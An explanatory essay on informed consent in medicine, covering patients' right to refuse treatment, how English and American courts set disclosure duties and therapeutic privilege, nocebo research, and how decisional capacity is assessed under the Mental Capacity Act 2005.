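# Medical expertise, informed consent and the right to refuse better advice

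## What doctors know and what patients may decide

Informed consent is a patient's voluntary permission for medical treatment, given while she is able to decide and after she has learned what matters to the decision. The idea came to dominate medical practice during the twentieth century, replacing an older ethic of trusting the doctor to know best. Doctors still know far more about disease than most of their patients. Yet an adult who is able to decide may refuse treatment that every doctor on the ward recommends, even if she will die without it.

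In *Kings College Hospital NHS Foundation Trust v C and V* (2015), Mr Justice MacDonald ruled on the case of C, a woman of about fifty whose kidneys had failed after a suicide attempt. He sat in the Court of Protection, the English court that makes decisions for adults who cannot make their own. C was on dialysis, in which a machine cleans the blood, for four hours three times a week. Her liver consultant gave her kidneys an 85 to 95% chance of recovering, but warned that the chance would drop below 20% if they had not fully recovered after three months. Her kidney specialist thought she would probably die within five to ten days if the dialysis stopped and her kidneys stayed as they were. C wanted to stop the dialysis. It hurt and exhausted her, she dreaded spending her life on a machine, and she did not want to grow old or poor or to live without her "sparkle".

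The hospital asked for authority to treat C anyway, under restraint if necessary. Two experienced psychiatrists thought she was unable to weigh her prognosis properly. MacDonald found the case finely balanced, but disagreed with them and held that she could decide for herself. He accepted that her decision could be called unwise and that her reasons might horrify many people, but he dismissed the hospital's application because an English court may override a refusal of life-saving treatment only when the patient is unable to decide.

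C did not claim to know more about kidneys than her doctors. On some days she dismissed their prognosis, which had not always been the same, but on others she accepted that she could get better and said she did not want to. "I know they need to save lives," she told a lawyer's representative. "But I've chosen a different route." The judge allowed the doctors to keep trying to persuade her, but not to treat her without her consent. The puzzle is why the decision was hers when everyone agreed that the doctors were the experts.

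### The three conditions of consent

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* explains "informed consent" as shorthand for consent from a person who has the relevant information, acts voluntarily and has the capacity to decide. The information condition concerns what the doctor discloses and, on most accounts, what the patient understands. Giving her a prognosis in obscure Latin does not inform her. Voluntariness rules out coercion, which most philosophers define as a threat to make someone seriously worse off unless she agrees. Medical practice is stricter and treats even a threat of slight pain as invalidating consent. Decisional capacity is the ability to make a particular decision at a particular time, so a patient may have it for one decision and lack it for another. The central question in C's case was whether she had the capacity to decide about dialysis.

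Consent also covers an act only as it was described. A man who lets a doctor touch his testicles to check for cancer has not permitted anything else the doctor might think useful during the exam.

These conditions apply much more strictly to consent than to refusal. Suppose a capable patient refuses a safe and urgent operation because he has misunderstood the facts, and there is no time to correct him. His refusal is uninformed, but present practice still forbids the surgeon to restrain him and operate, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. The surgeon needs valid consent to operate, and an uninformed refusal does not provide it.

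### Knowing and commanding

Part of the puzzle comes from the word "authority", which has two meanings. Epistemic authority is standing to be believed because one knows more about a subject. Practical authority is the power to give others a duty to act by directing them to do so. A judge or a tax office has practical authority regardless of expertise, while a good encyclopedia has epistemic authority but cannot give orders.

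In *The Idea of Legitimate Authority in the Practice of Medicine*, the philosopher Applbaum (2017) asked what kind of authority doctors have. On his account, someone who governs others can change what they owe, what others owe them and what they may do. A doctor's expertise instead gives a patient who cannot check the science a reason to believe a medical claim simply because the doctor makes it. The claim gives her a reason to act only through that belief, and only in so far as the right thing to do depends on whether the claim is true.

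Applbaum then compares the doctor with a weather forecaster on the radio. If you ignore the advice to carry an umbrella, you will probably get wet. You have not wronged the forecaster, you have lost no entitlement, and the radio station cannot punish you. If you ignore your doctor's instruction to take your pills, you will probably stay ill, and everything else is the same: no breach of a duty to the doctor, and no penalty from the hospital. Both know better than you do, and neither governs you. (Applbaum's own idea of authority is a little wider than the definition above, because he thinks a legitimate authority may sometimes enforce a rule on people who have no moral duty to obey it. The forecaster lacks that power too.)

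The comparison with weather forecasters shows that knowledge does not by itself bring a right to command, since forecasters know a great deal and have no such right. But it does not show that nobody should give doctors that right. A legislature could pass a law making prescriptions compulsory, and a defender of that law would say that saving lives matters more than keeping people dry.

Medicine also differs from forecasting in a way that favours the patient. A forecaster's work ends when the forecast is issued. To enforce their advice on C, her doctors would have had to sedate her almost to unconsciousness in a high-dependency unit at least once every five days, and perhaps insert a new tube into a large vein each time. Enforcing medical advice often means doing something to a patient's body, which is one reason the law of consent grew out of the law of assault.

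### From concealment to consent

Medicine did not always work this way. *Decorum*, a treatise attributed to Hippocrates, advises doctors to "conceal most things from the patient," give orders cheerfully, and reveal nothing about the patient's condition or future. (The Stanford entry wrongly places the quoted line in the Hippocratic Oath.)

Plato wrote in the *Republic* that just as a sick man must go to the physician, whoever needs governing must go to the man who is able to govern. The idea is that ruling is a skill few people have, and that the rest do badly to put it to a vote. In the *Laws*, he also describes how a doctor who explains too much will be mocked as a fool for educating a patient who wanted to get well, not to become a doctor.

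The modern law has a less philosophical source. Mary Schloendorff came to the New York Hospital in January 1908 with a stomach disorder, and a doctor there found a lump. *Schloendorff v. The Society of the New York Hospital* (Court of Appeals of New York, 1914) sets out her account that she agreed to an examination under ether and told several people that there must be no operation. While she was unconscious, surgeons removed a fibroid tumour. She then developed gangrene in her left arm and lost some of her fingers. The doctors and many of the nurses contradicted her, but the trial judge had directed a verdict for the hospital, so the appeal court had to take her story as true.

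Justice Benjamin Cardozo wrote that a patient has "a right to determine what shall be done with his own body", and that a surgeon who operates without consent commits an assault. He limited the right to people "of adult years and sound mind", and made an exception for emergencies in which the patient is unconscious and the operation cannot wait. Lawyers have quoted him ever since, but they less often mention that the patient, Mary Schloendorff, lost her case. Cardozo reasoned that the surgeons might have owed her damages, but she had sued the hospital, and they were not its servants.

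Cardozo's rule required consent, but not *informed* consent. According to *Defining Consent*, a guide from Louisiana State University's law school, consent historically meant only getting the patient's permission before starting. A separate line of court decisions on disclosure later created a duty to explain the risks and alternatives.

Research ethics came to consent by a different route. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 responded to the cruelty of Nazi experiments by making the subject's voluntary consent "absolutely essential", and it asked that the subject understand enough to make an enlightened decision. From the 1970s, writers such as Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and James Childress put autonomy, or self-rule, at the centre of medical ethics. Beauchamp and Childress compared the autonomous person to an independent government that manages its own territory and sets its own policies. They were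 using politics to explain medicine, whereas Plato had used the doctor as a model for the ruler. Scholars still dispute whether autonomy can support everything these writers base on it.

### A right to refuse, with no matching right to demand

The comparison with a state can mislead, because a patient's sovereignty is mostly the power to refuse. She can stop a treatment but cannot order one.

The leading English decision on this is the Court of Appeal's *Burke, R (on the application of) v General Medical Council & Ors* (2005). Leslie Burke, 45, had a degenerative brain condition that would eventually leave him unable to swallow, though his mind would stay clear almost to the end. He feared that doctors would then decide his life was no longer worth living and withdraw his feeding tube. He challenged guidance from the General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, and a High Court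 judge found for him in very broad terms. Dyer (2005) reported in *Court rules in favour of GMC's guidance on withholding treatment* that doctors worried the ruling could force them to provide futile or harmful treatment on demand.

The Court of Appeal set the ruling aside and endorsed a sequence for treatment decisions. The doctor works out which treatments would benefit the patient overall, then offers them and explains the risks and benefits of each. The patient may accept one, in which case the doctor goes ahead, or refuse them all, for good reasons, irrational reasons or none. If she asks for a treatment the doctor has not offered, he should discuss it with her, but need not provide it if he thinks it clinically unjustified. He should then offer to arrange a second opinion.

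In the court's analysis, a patient's apparent right to choose between treatments therefore comes from the doctor's duty to offer something that serves the patient's interests and the patient's right to refuse it. On this view, a woman who refuses surgery may be given tablets instead, but she has no right to demand them.

None of this exposed Burke to the death he feared. A doctor who deliberately ended a capable patient's life by stopping his feeding, when the patient wanted to live, would have no defence to a charge of murder. The duty to feed the patient comes from the hospital's duty of care, and his wish only underlines it. The Judicial Communications Office's *Judgment Summary* (2005) told the public that the outcome "does not mean that Mr. Burke has lost".

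Patients have a stronger right to refuse treatment than to demand it because a refusal only requires the doctor to refrain from acting, while a demand requires her labour, perhaps against her judgement, and often somebody else's money. Applbaum makes both points, arguing that physicians also govern themselves and may protect the integrity of their calling, and that patients have no standing to command public resources. For example, a patient whose wish for the next available kidney is fully autonomous may still have to join a waiting list.

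English judges have held to this limit, including for patients who cannot speak for themselves. Robert Barnor, aged 68, never regained consciousness after a stroke in April 2025, and his family wanted his dialysis to continue when his doctors did not. In the Court of Appeal's *Townsend v Epsom and St Helier University Hospitals NHS Trust* (2026), Lord Justice Baker repeated that no court can compel doctors to give treatment they consider clinically inappropriate. But he also held that the hospital had been wrong to treat the matter as purely clinical. When a patient cannot decide and the family and doctors disagree about life-sustaining treatment, a judge must decide whether continuing is in the patient's best interests. Barnor died on the day the next hearing was due. The Supreme Court is to decide whether the NHS body that commissions a patient's care has a legal duty to bring such disputes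 to court, according to Evangelicals Now's *Court questions* (2026).

### Paternalism and harm to others

Paternalism is interference with a person's choice for that person's own good. MacDonald would have authorised it if he had let the hospital dialyse C against her will when she was able to decide. He explained his refusal partly by quoting John Stuart Mill's claim in *On Liberty* (1859) that the individual is sovereign over her own body and mind.

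Under Mill's harm principle, which sets the limit of individual sovereignty, society may use force or pressure against a person's will only to prevent harm to others. Her own good, physical or moral, is not a sufficient reason. Others may argue and plead with her, as C's doctors remained free to do, but they may not compel her. Like Cardozo after him, Mill applied this only to adults of sound mind.

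The principle depends on a distinction between self-regarding choices, which mainly affect the chooser, and other-regarding choices, which harm or bind other people. The word "mainly" is needed because almost everything a person does also affects someone else. C's death would be a loss to her three daughters, even though the two eldest supported her decision, and a critic of Mill can fairly ask how large such a loss must be before the choice stops counting as self-regarding.

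Medical ethics has a similar limit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states the consent requirement with an exception for severe danger to third parties. It also points out that hardly anyone thinks a change in traffic rules needs each road user's consent, although the change may affect how many of them die.

The patient's right to refuse also interests political theorists. Some of them defend epistocracy, which means rule by those who know best, or a system that gives such people more political power than others. Their oldest argument is Plato's comparison of the ruler to a physician. One common reply is that majorities can be reliable. By the Condorcet jury theorem, if voters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority of a large group is very likely to be right. This reply can't justify the patient's right, because one patient can overrule a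 whole hospital. That right must rest on something else, and a democrat may hope that the same thing protects voters. The philosopher David Estlund calls Plato's mistake the expert/boss fallacy, which is to infer a right to command from superior knowledge alone. But a vote on a political question such as traffic rules differs from C's refusal of treatment because it helps settle what happens to everybody else.

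## What patients must be told and when doctors may withhold it

C could weigh dialysis against death because her doctors had told her what it offered and when her chances would fall. To get her agreement, they could have misled her by saying that her kidneys would probably recover and leaving out the three-month warning. She would still have had the legal right to refuse, but the doctors would largely have made the decision for her. A right to decide therefore needs a rule about what doctors must disclose, and courts have disagreed about who should set it.

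### One birth under three standards

The leading British case, the UK Supreme Court's *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), arose from a birth in 1999. Nadine Montgomery, who was expecting her first baby, was just over five feet tall and had diabetes, which tends to make babies large and broad in the shoulders. Diabetic mothers had a 9 to 10% risk of shoulder dystocia, in which the baby's head comes out but the shoulders stick. Staff can usually free the baby, but 11% of mothers in these cases bleed heavily afterwards. According to the evidence, the risk of nerve damage to the baby's arm was about 0.2%, and the risk of cerebral palsy or death from a trapped umbilical cord was less than 0.1%.

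Montgomery's obstetrician, Dina McLellan, told her that the baby was large but did not mention shoulder dystocia. McLellan later explained that serious injury to the baby was very unlikely, and that any diabetic woman told of the risk would ask for a caesarean section, which McLellan thought was not in mothers' interests. Montgomery had said more than once that she was worried about the baby's size. McLellan said she would have described the risk if Montgomery had asked about it specifically, and Montgomery could have had a caesarean if she had asked for one.

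The baby's shoulders got stuck, and McLellan needed twelve minutes to deliver him. During that time the umbilical cord was wholly or partly blocked. He has a paralysed arm and cerebral palsy affecting all four limbs, both of which a planned caesarean would have prevented.

Under the *professional standard*, a doctor must disclose what a responsible body of doctors would disclose. British lawyers call this the Bolam test, after a 1957 case, and the House of Lords largely applied it to warnings in *Sidaway* (1985). Montgomery's two expert witnesses thought McLellan should have discussed the risk, but the hospital's two thought her silence acceptable. Support from one responsible body of opinion is enough for a defence, so Montgomery lost twice in the Scottish courts.

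Under the *reasonable-patient standard*, the doctor must disclose any risk that a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably think significant. McLellan's excuse that nearly every diabetic woman would choose differently if told of the risk now counts against her, because a risk that would change so many women's choices matters to reasonable patients.

The *individual-patient standard* requires disclosure of whatever the particular patient would think significant. It adds little in Montgomery's case, because her repeated worries led to the same answer. It matters more when a patient has an unusual stake in one outcome, as in an Australian case that the UK Supreme Court discussed. The patient, who was already blind in one eye, had asked anxiously about the risks of an operation that might blind the other.

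The D.C. Circuit, an American appeal court, had already explained in *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972) why the individual standard is hard to apply by itself. Jerry Canterbury, a 19-year-old typist at the FBI, had a spinal operation for back pain in 1959. His surgeon, William Spence, did not tell him that about 1% of such operations lead to paralysis, and told his mother that it was no more serious than any other operation. The next day Canterbury fell from his hospital bed, and hours later he could not move his legs. He still needed crutches at the trial nine years later. The parties disputed whether the surgery or the fall had paralysed him, and the appeal court ordered a new trial.

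The judges held that doctors must tell patients about the risks that would matter to a reasonable patient. They rejected the professional standard because they doubted that doctors had any real custom about what to tell patients, and thought that witnesses might pass off their own opinions as one. They also reasoned that doctors would limit a patient's right to decide if they controlled how much he may know. The judges did not let each patient's own view settle the matter either, because a doctor cannot read minds and an injured patient will naturally say afterwards that the risk would have mattered.

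They took the same approach to damages. A patient could recover only if a prudent person in his position would have declined the treatment after a proper warning. This protects doctors from hindsight, but a patient with sincere but eccentric priorities may lose his chance to act on them and receive no compensation.

In Montgomery's case the UK Supreme Court combined the two patient-centred standards. Doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of material risks. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to attach significance to it, or if the doctor knows or should know that this particular patient would. The judges refused to set a percentage threshold, because a small chance of a terrible outcome may matter more than a large chance of a trivial one.

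They also stopped relying on patients to ask about risks. Lord Diplock, one of the *Sidaway* judges, had thought that unrequested warnings could only put people off treatment they needed, though he accepted that a highly educated man like a judge would want to know the risks and could ask. But the patients who know least are the least able to ask specific questions. Even Montgomery, who had a science degree and two doctors in her family, had expressed only a general worry.

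The court conceded that its rule would make lawsuits less predictable and that consultations are short, but it thought the dignity of patients justified the rule despite these problems. It also warned doctors against overwhelming patients with technical detail and then having them sign a consent form.

### Who decides which alternatives count

The Montgomery test covers reasonable alternative treatments as well as risks. In *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), the UK Supreme Court gave the medical profession back the job of deciding which alternatives are reasonable. Neil McCulloch, aged 39, went into hospital with chest pains in 2012. His cardiologist did not mention anti-inflammatory drugs such as ibuprofen, because he was not in pain when she saw him and she had no clear diagnosis of pericarditis, an inflammation around the heart. He died of a cardiac arrest the day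 after he went home. Some doctors would have prescribed the drugs, while others supported the cardiologist.

The judges explained the rule with an invented example in which a condition has ten possible treatments and the doctor thinks only four are reasonable. She need not mention the other six if a responsible body of medical opinion supports ruling them out, even if other responsible doctors would have offered one of them. She must describe the four, with the risks and advantages of each, and the option of no treatment if that is reasonable too.

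McCulloch's family had argued in the UK Supreme Court that this would undo much of *Montgomery*. A judgement that a treatment is unsuitable often includes a judgement about which risks are worth taking, and the patient might disagree with it. What she is told will also depend on which doctor she sees. The court replied that the family's rule would make doctors describe treatments they considered clinically inappropriate, overwhelm patients with information, and leave doctors unsure what the law required.

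No consultation can cover everything that some competent doctor might try, but a patient who has never heard of an option cannot ask for a second opinion about it. McLellan could hardly have used the McCulloch rule to justify not mentioning a caesarean, since Montgomery could have had one on request. But an obstetrician more firmly opposed to caesareans, with the support of respectable colleagues, could decide that one was not a reasonable option. Professional guidance gives patients some protection. Under the GMC's *Decision making and consent*, British doctors should tell patients, where relevant, about their right to a second opinion and any treatment the doctor believes would be better than what the doctor can offer. This does not help when the doctor wrongly thinks a treatment is worse.

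### Therapeutic privilege

Therapeutic privilege is a doctor's legal excuse for withholding information that would seriously harm the patient. In Canterbury v. Spence, the D.C. Circuit accepted it where disclosure would leave the patient too ill or distraught to decide rationally, hinder treatment or cause psychological damage. The doctor must produce evidence that the privilege applies, and may still have to tell a close relative. Spence had said that warnings could cause bad psychological reactions, but nothing in the evidence suggested that Canterbury was unusually fragile.

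The obvious objection to the privilege is that it lets doctors hide facts to prevent patients from refusing treatment. Spence also testified that a warning might deter patients from surgery they needed, and McLellan gave much the same reason for not warning her patient. Both courts rejected this as a reason for silence. The UK Supreme Court allows doctors to withhold information only if they reasonably consider that disclosure would be seriously detrimental to the patient's health. It said they must not use the exception to stop a patient making a choice they think is bad for her.

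Professional codes are at least as strict. The GMC tells doctors that "serious harm" means more than the patient becoming upset, refusing treatment or choosing something else, and that they should take legal advice before relying on the exception. Under the American Medical Association's stricter guidance, *Withholding Information from Patients* (2022), it is unethical to withhold relevant information without the patient's knowledge or consent, except in an emergency when the patient cannot decide. Doctors may give bad news gradually, as the patient can take it in, if they have a definite plan to tell her the rest.

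These limits rest on a distinction between harm that comes from hearing a fact and harm that comes from acting on it. The distinction is clear in principle but can blur on a ward, because a doctor who is sure that refusal will kill the patient can easily persuade himself that the truth is bad for her health. *The 'therapeutic privilege exception'* (Carr, 2023) notes that defendants rarely invoke the privilege and even more rarely succeed with it. This is only mildly reassuring, since most successful concealment never reaches a judge. Patients seldom sue over a risk that never came about, and the D.C. Circuit would award them nothing if they did.

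### When the warning does the harm

The best argument for withholding information is the nocebo effect, in which people get unpleasant symptoms because they expect them. In these cases the warning itself causes harm, whatever the patient decides.

*Influencing Side-Effects to Medicinal Treatments* (Webster and Rubin, 2019) reviewed 27 trials of brief psychological methods for reducing the side effects of real medicines. Leaving out information about side effects had the strongest and most consistent effect. In one trial of 107 men taking finasteride for an enlarged prostate, researchers told only about half of them that the drug might, uncommonly, cause erectile dysfunction, loss of libido or problems with ejaculation. A year later, 43.6% of the men who had been warned reported at least one of these problems, against 15.3% of the rest. Taken at face value, these figures mean that the warning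 caused almost two-thirds of the complaints among the men who heard it.

The evidence that warning patients about side effects can cause them may be weaker than it looks. Webster and Rubin rated the evidence on omitting information as very low quality, and most of the trials they reviewed relied on patients' own reports. A man who has heard that a drug can affect his sex life may just be more willing to mention a problem he would have had anyway. Church, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Nocebo effects in long-term health conditions*, reviewed 13 experiments on people with chronic illnesses and found mixed results. In one, psychiatric outpatients who had *not* received side-effect information reported more side effects and were more likely to stop their medicine, though the researchers had not assigned them to groups at random. In another, 17 people with asthma breathed something harmless,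 and those who believed it could provoke asthma showed more inflammation in their airways, which is hard to explain as a change in reporting. The randomised pilot trial *Nocebo effects by providing informed consent in shared decision making?* detected neither harm nor benefit from fuller information, but it may have been too small to do so.

Nocebo effects are probably real, but their size in ordinary practice is uncertain. Even if the finasteride result is exactly right, not warning patients about erectile dysfunction has drawbacks. The drug itself would cause it in some men, and a man who had never heard of the link might blame his age and keep taking the pills. Others would rather put up with the prostate trouble than take the chance. For them the risk is material, and hiding it takes away the choice that the law is meant to protect.

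A compromise is to let patients agree to hear less, which Franklin Miller and Luana Colloca call "authorized concealment". Under the terms set out in *The Nocebo Effect*, the doctor explains how expectations can produce symptoms, and the patient may then choose not to hear about mild, brief side effects. The doctor must still disclose serious or lasting ones, whatever the patient prefers. *Variation in the extent to which patient information leaflets describe potential benefits*, a commentary on leaflets for people in clinical trials, objects that nobody can judge what they are giving up if they don't know what it is. This is a strong argument against letting patients waive disclosure with no idea of what they will miss, but it is weaker here because the patient knows that she is missing only minor and temporary effects.

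Patients seem to want a say in whether doctors withhold information about side effects. In the online experiment *Informing About the Nocebo Effect Affects Patients' Need for Information About Antidepressants*, most wanted to hear about every possible side effect, and accepted hearing less only after they had learned about nocebo effects. A doctor might also disclose everything and explain the nocebo effect as well. *Diagnostic Communication and the Care That Follows* describes a chemotherapy trial that tested this. It found no benefit at ten days, but symptom scores were about 4 points better out of 70 at twelve weeks. Nearly a third of the patients were lost to follow-up. Nobody yet knows whether explaining the nocebo effect works as well as withholding information about side effects.

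### From hiding cancer to posting it online

Doctors' views on disclosure changed well before British law did. Donald Oken's *What to Tell Cancer Patients* (1961) surveyed about 200 doctors at a Chicago hospital and found that roughly 90% preferred not to tell patients they had cancer. Novack, Plumer and colleagues sent the same questionnaire to 699 staff at a university hospital for *Changes in Physicians' Attitudes Toward Telling the Cancer Patient* (1979), and 97% of the 264 who replied preferred to tell patients. Each survey covered only one hospital, but sampling is unlikely to explain so large a reversal. Both recorded doctors' stated preferences, which may differ from what they did. Leonard Morse, who chaired the AMA's ethics council, told Medical Economics that earlier doctors who knew a patient well had considered it compassionate to withhold bad news and tell a close relative instead.

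In the United States, doctors may no longer get the chance to withhold a test result. Federal rules that took effect in 2021 require hospitals to release most results to patients electronically without delay, so a patient may open a biopsy report before her doctor has read it. *Perspectives of Patients About Immediate Access to Test Results Through an Online Patient Portal* (Steitz, Turer and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 8,139 patients at four academic medical centres. About 96% wanted their results immediately, even if no doctor had reviewed them. Seeing the results first had made about 17% of those with abnormal results more worried, compared with 5% of those with normal ones. Fewer than one in five of the people contacted replied, and all of them had already chosen to look at results online, so the survey probably overstates how many patients in general want immediate access.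 Even so, it is evidence against the old assumption that patients must want to be protected from bad news.

### When officials keep the public calm

Governments sometimes withhold alarming facts for the reasons doctors once gave. On 7 February 2020, US President Donald Trump told the journalist Bob Woodward in a recorded interview that the new coronavirus spread through the air and was deadlier than even severe flu. In public, he kept comparing it with ordinary flu into March. On 19 March he told Woodward that he had wanted to play down the danger, and still did, "because I don't want to create a panic". Woodward published the interviews in his book *Rage* in September 2020.

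Trump argued in his defence that a leader should keep people calm, and there is a serious case for this. A frightened patient mostly harms herself, but a frightened public can also harm others by buying up masks that hospitals need or blocking roads that ambulances use. Health news can also lead people to harm themselves. Webster and Rubin cite an estimate that media coverage of the side effects of statins, which lower cholesterol, led about 200,000 patients to stop taking them as directed. This was predicted to cause 2,000 more heart attacks, strokes and similar events over ten years.

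Against this, an older person deciding in February whether to go to a crowded church needed to know how dangerous the virus was. Officials may also be wrong about panic. The sociologist Lee Clarke (2002), in *Panic: Myth or Reality?*, drew on decades of research into disasters and concluded that people rarely lose control in them. (Much of what Trump told Woodward was also in the newspapers by then, so it is hard to say how many people he misled.)

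Officials, unlike most doctors, also have a political motive to withhold bad news. Bad news about an epidemic often reflects badly on the government's handling of it, and Trump was seeking re-election that year. A politician who hides such news deprives voters of evidence they need to judge him. The risk of harm to other people might justify a short delay, for instance while hospitals secure masks, with a fixed date for telling the public the rest. It is much harder to use that risk to justify weeks of reassurance that the speaker did not believe.

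## How doctors and courts test whether a patient can decide

Accurate information helps a patient only if she can use it. If the judge had found C unable to weigh the information she had, he would have decided about the dialysis himself, according to her best interests. How doctors and judges test decisional capacity can therefore determine whether a patient makes her own decision.

### Four abilities and one refusal

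Most doctors look for four abilities that the psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum and the psychologist Thomas Grisso set out in 1988. A patient must be able to express a choice, understand what her doctors tell her, appreciate that it applies to her, and reason about her options. Fogal and Schwan call this the standard approach in *Ditching decision-making capacity* (2023), though they want to get rid of it.

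Appreciation is easy to mistake for understanding. A man who can explain how gangrene kills but insists that his own blackened toes are only dirty understands the facts without appreciating that they apply to him.

In 1997 Grisso, Appelbaum and a colleague published an interview based on the list, the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Treatment (MacCAT-T). To test understanding, the interviewer describes the patient's disorder and the proposed treatment, with its risks and benefits, and asks her to explain them in her own words. To test appreciation, he asks whether she doubts that she has the disorder or that the treatment could help her, and why. To test reasoning, he asks how she compares the options and what each would mean for her daily life, then checks whether her choice follows from her answers. He also notes whether she can state a choice. *Depression and decision-making capacity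 for treatment or research* describes the MacCAT-T as a way to gather and organise information about a patient's abilities. It produces a score for each ability but has no overall pass mark, so deciding whether the patient has capacity still requires judgement.

The case of JB, a 62-year-old woman with paranoid schizophrenia and diabetes, illustrates each ability. Gangrene had mummified her right foot, which came off by itself in January 2014 and left an open wound. Surgeons wanted to amputate part of the leg to close the wound before it became infected. JB often refused, and in *Heart of England NHS Foundation Trust v JB* (2014) the hospital asked Mr Justice Peter Jackson, in the Court of Protection, to declare that she could not decide.

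JB did not express a steady choice. She agreed to surgery on some occasions, and signed a consent form two days before the hospital went to court. Jackson warned against confusing indecision with incapacity, because many people cope with a horrible dilemma by wavering or avoiding it. (Her doctors wavered too. The form covered an amputation above the knee, the hospital then asked the court to approve one through the knee, and during the hearing it switched to one below the knee.)

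A psychiatrist, Pravin Prabhakaran, took her through the possible operations. She understood the main benefits and risks of each, including the risk of death, though she often paused for a long time before answering.

Appreciation was her weakest point. Her community psychiatrist said she played down her illness and tended to disbelieve her doctors. In October she had thought that fresh dressings might heal the foot. But a surgeon, Jack Collin, thought it natural for patients to play down bad news, and said few patients could have given a better account of their medical history.

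JB said she wanted to keep as much of her leg as possible and have some hope of walking. Somebody without schizophrenia might well give the same reasons, and the community psychiatrist could not give a clear example of irrational thinking. Jackson held that JB could decide for herself.

### The legal test in England

Jackson was applying the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, which covers England and Wales. Under the Act, a person is unable to decide if she cannot understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate a decision. She only needs to retain the information for a short time. The Act does not list appreciation separately, and much of it is considered under "use or weigh". *Broad concepts and messy realities* (Kim, Kane and colleagues, 2021), a study of court judgments, found that judges gave several kinds of reason under that phrase.

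The *Mental Capacity Act 2005* requires everyone to assume that a patient can decide unless somebody shows it is more likely than not that she can't. Before treating her as unable to decide, doctors must take all practicable steps to help her, such as using simpler language or pictures. They may not treat her as unable merely because her decision is unwise.

Because the test concerns one matter at one time, a feverish patient may fail it on Monday and pass it on Thursday. Her inability must come from an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain, so a healthy person who makes one disastrous decision after another is beyond the Act's reach. (Children have rules of their own.)

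The courts had worked out much of this before Parliament did. *Re C*, decided in October 1993 and reported in 1994, concerned a man of 68 with paranoid schizophrenia who had spent almost thirty years in Broadmoor, a secure psychiatric hospital. When he developed gangrene in his foot, a surgeon gave him at best a 15% chance of surviving without an amputation below the knee. The man said he would "rather die with two feet than live with one", according to *The Right to Choose* (1994), a commentary in the Singapore Journal of Legal Studies. He agreed to a smaller operation to remove dead tissue, and the immediate danger passed. The hospital would not rule out a future amputation, so he asked for an injunction.

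The Independent's *Law Report* explained that Mr Justice Thorpe asked whether the man could take in and retain the information, believe it, and weigh it to reach a choice. Belief was the difficult part because the man had delusions of an international medical career in which he had never lost a patient, and was sure that God would not let him die. Thorpe still found that "in his own way he believes it", and granted the injunction. This was a generous reading, and the Act's later list does not include belief.

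Ms B, a 43-year-old who had run a department at a hospital, was paralysed from the neck down by a bleed in her spinal cord in February 2001. She could not breathe without a ventilator, and in April she formally asked the hospital to switch it off. According to the England and Wales High Court's judgment in *Ms B v An NHS Hospital Trust* (2002), two hospital psychiatrists found that she could decide, and staff agreed to give her three days to say goodbye to her family and friends. Then one psychiatrist reversed her finding, the other changed his to match, and the staff cancelled the arrangements.

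An outside psychiatrist found in August that Ms B was capable of deciding. The hospital accepted this, but her doctors still would not switch off the ventilator. They offered instead to spend about three weeks reducing the number of breaths it supplied, without increasing the number again if she could not manage. She refused, partly because the plan did not include painkillers.

Dame Elizabeth Butler-Sloss stressed that she was ruling on whether Ms B could decide, not on whether Ms B should live. She held that Ms B had capacity and that the hospital had been treating her unlawfully. According to The Independent's *Miss B*, the judge awarded £100 in damages. Under *Ms B v An NHS Hospital Trust*, doctors who cannot bring themselves to carry out a capable patient's wishes must find others who will.

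### Raising the bar with the risk

All four abilities come in degrees, so somebody must decide how much ability is enough. The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock argued for a sliding scale, on which riskier choices require more ability. Giving up a ventilator, for example, requires much more than choosing between two similar antibiotics. The English Court of Appeal used similar language in a 1992 case about a blood transfusion: "The more serious the decision, the greater the capacity required."

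Berens and Kim (2022), in *Should Assessments of Decision-Making Capacity Be Risk-Sensitive?*, reviewed 41 works on risk-sensitive assessment, of which 22 supported it. Defenders often point out that doctors can make two mistakes: honouring a harmful choice by someone who lacked the capacity to make it, or overriding someone who had that capacity. They argue that the first mistake does more harm as the danger grows, so doctors should guard against it more carefully. But the second mistake also becomes worse, since forcing dialysis on C would have wronged her far more than choosing her antibiotic for her.

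The scale requires a patient to have more decision-making ability for riskier choices. Suppose a man with mild dementia has pneumonia that antibiotics will almost certainly cure. Accepting them is safe, so he needs only modest ability to consent. Refusing them could kill him, so he needs much more ability to refuse. If his ability falls between the two levels, his doctors may act on his consent but must ignore his refusal. Buchanan and Brock openly accepted this odd result.

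Critics such as Charles Culver, Bernard Gert and Mark Wicclair think it makes no sense. They argue that the man needs to understand the same facts about the same two options whichever he picks, and that he doesn't really have a choice if only one answer will count. Culver and Gert also thought that the scale confuses the question of whether a patient is able to decide with the question of whether doctors should respect his decision. Wicclair added that if a doctor may call a patient incapable because the stakes are high, the promise to respect capable patients covers only the refusals that the doctor finds acceptable.

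Wicclair suggested that risky choices seem to need more ability because they are often more complicated. This does not explain every case, because some deadly choices are simple. Ms B, for example, had no trouble seeing that she would die without the ventilator.

Brock replied that accepting and refusing are separate decisions reached by different reasoning, so a person might be able to make one and not the other. This is hard to believe of the man with pneumonia, who has to compare the same two outcomes whether he accepts or refuses. Govert den Hartogh argues more convincingly that doctors may have no reason to test whether a patient who agrees to sensible treatment can decide, but that a dangerous refusal gives them one. If they then find that the patient can't decide, that finding applies to his consent as well.

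In twelve of the works that Berens and Kim reviewed, the required level of ability stays fixed, and risk changes only how sure the assessor must be that the patient has reached it. A doctor who is 80% sure might let the patient choose an antibiotic, but want to be surer before switching off a ventilator. Graber (2021) defends this kind of view in *Justifying risk-related standards of capacity via autonomy alone*, and none of the critics in the review attacked it.

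The idea that riskier decisions require a higher standard of capacity does not fully fit English law. A psychiatrist who assessed JB wrote that "one needs to be certain of her capacity". The judge, Jackson, objected because the Mental Capacity Act puts the burden of proof on the hospital and sets one standard for every case. Doctors may investigate a dangerous refusal more thoroughly, but they may not require certainty that the patient has capacity. The Act also includes the likely consequences of deciding "one way or another" in the relevant information, which suggests that a patient who can accept a treatment can also refuse it.

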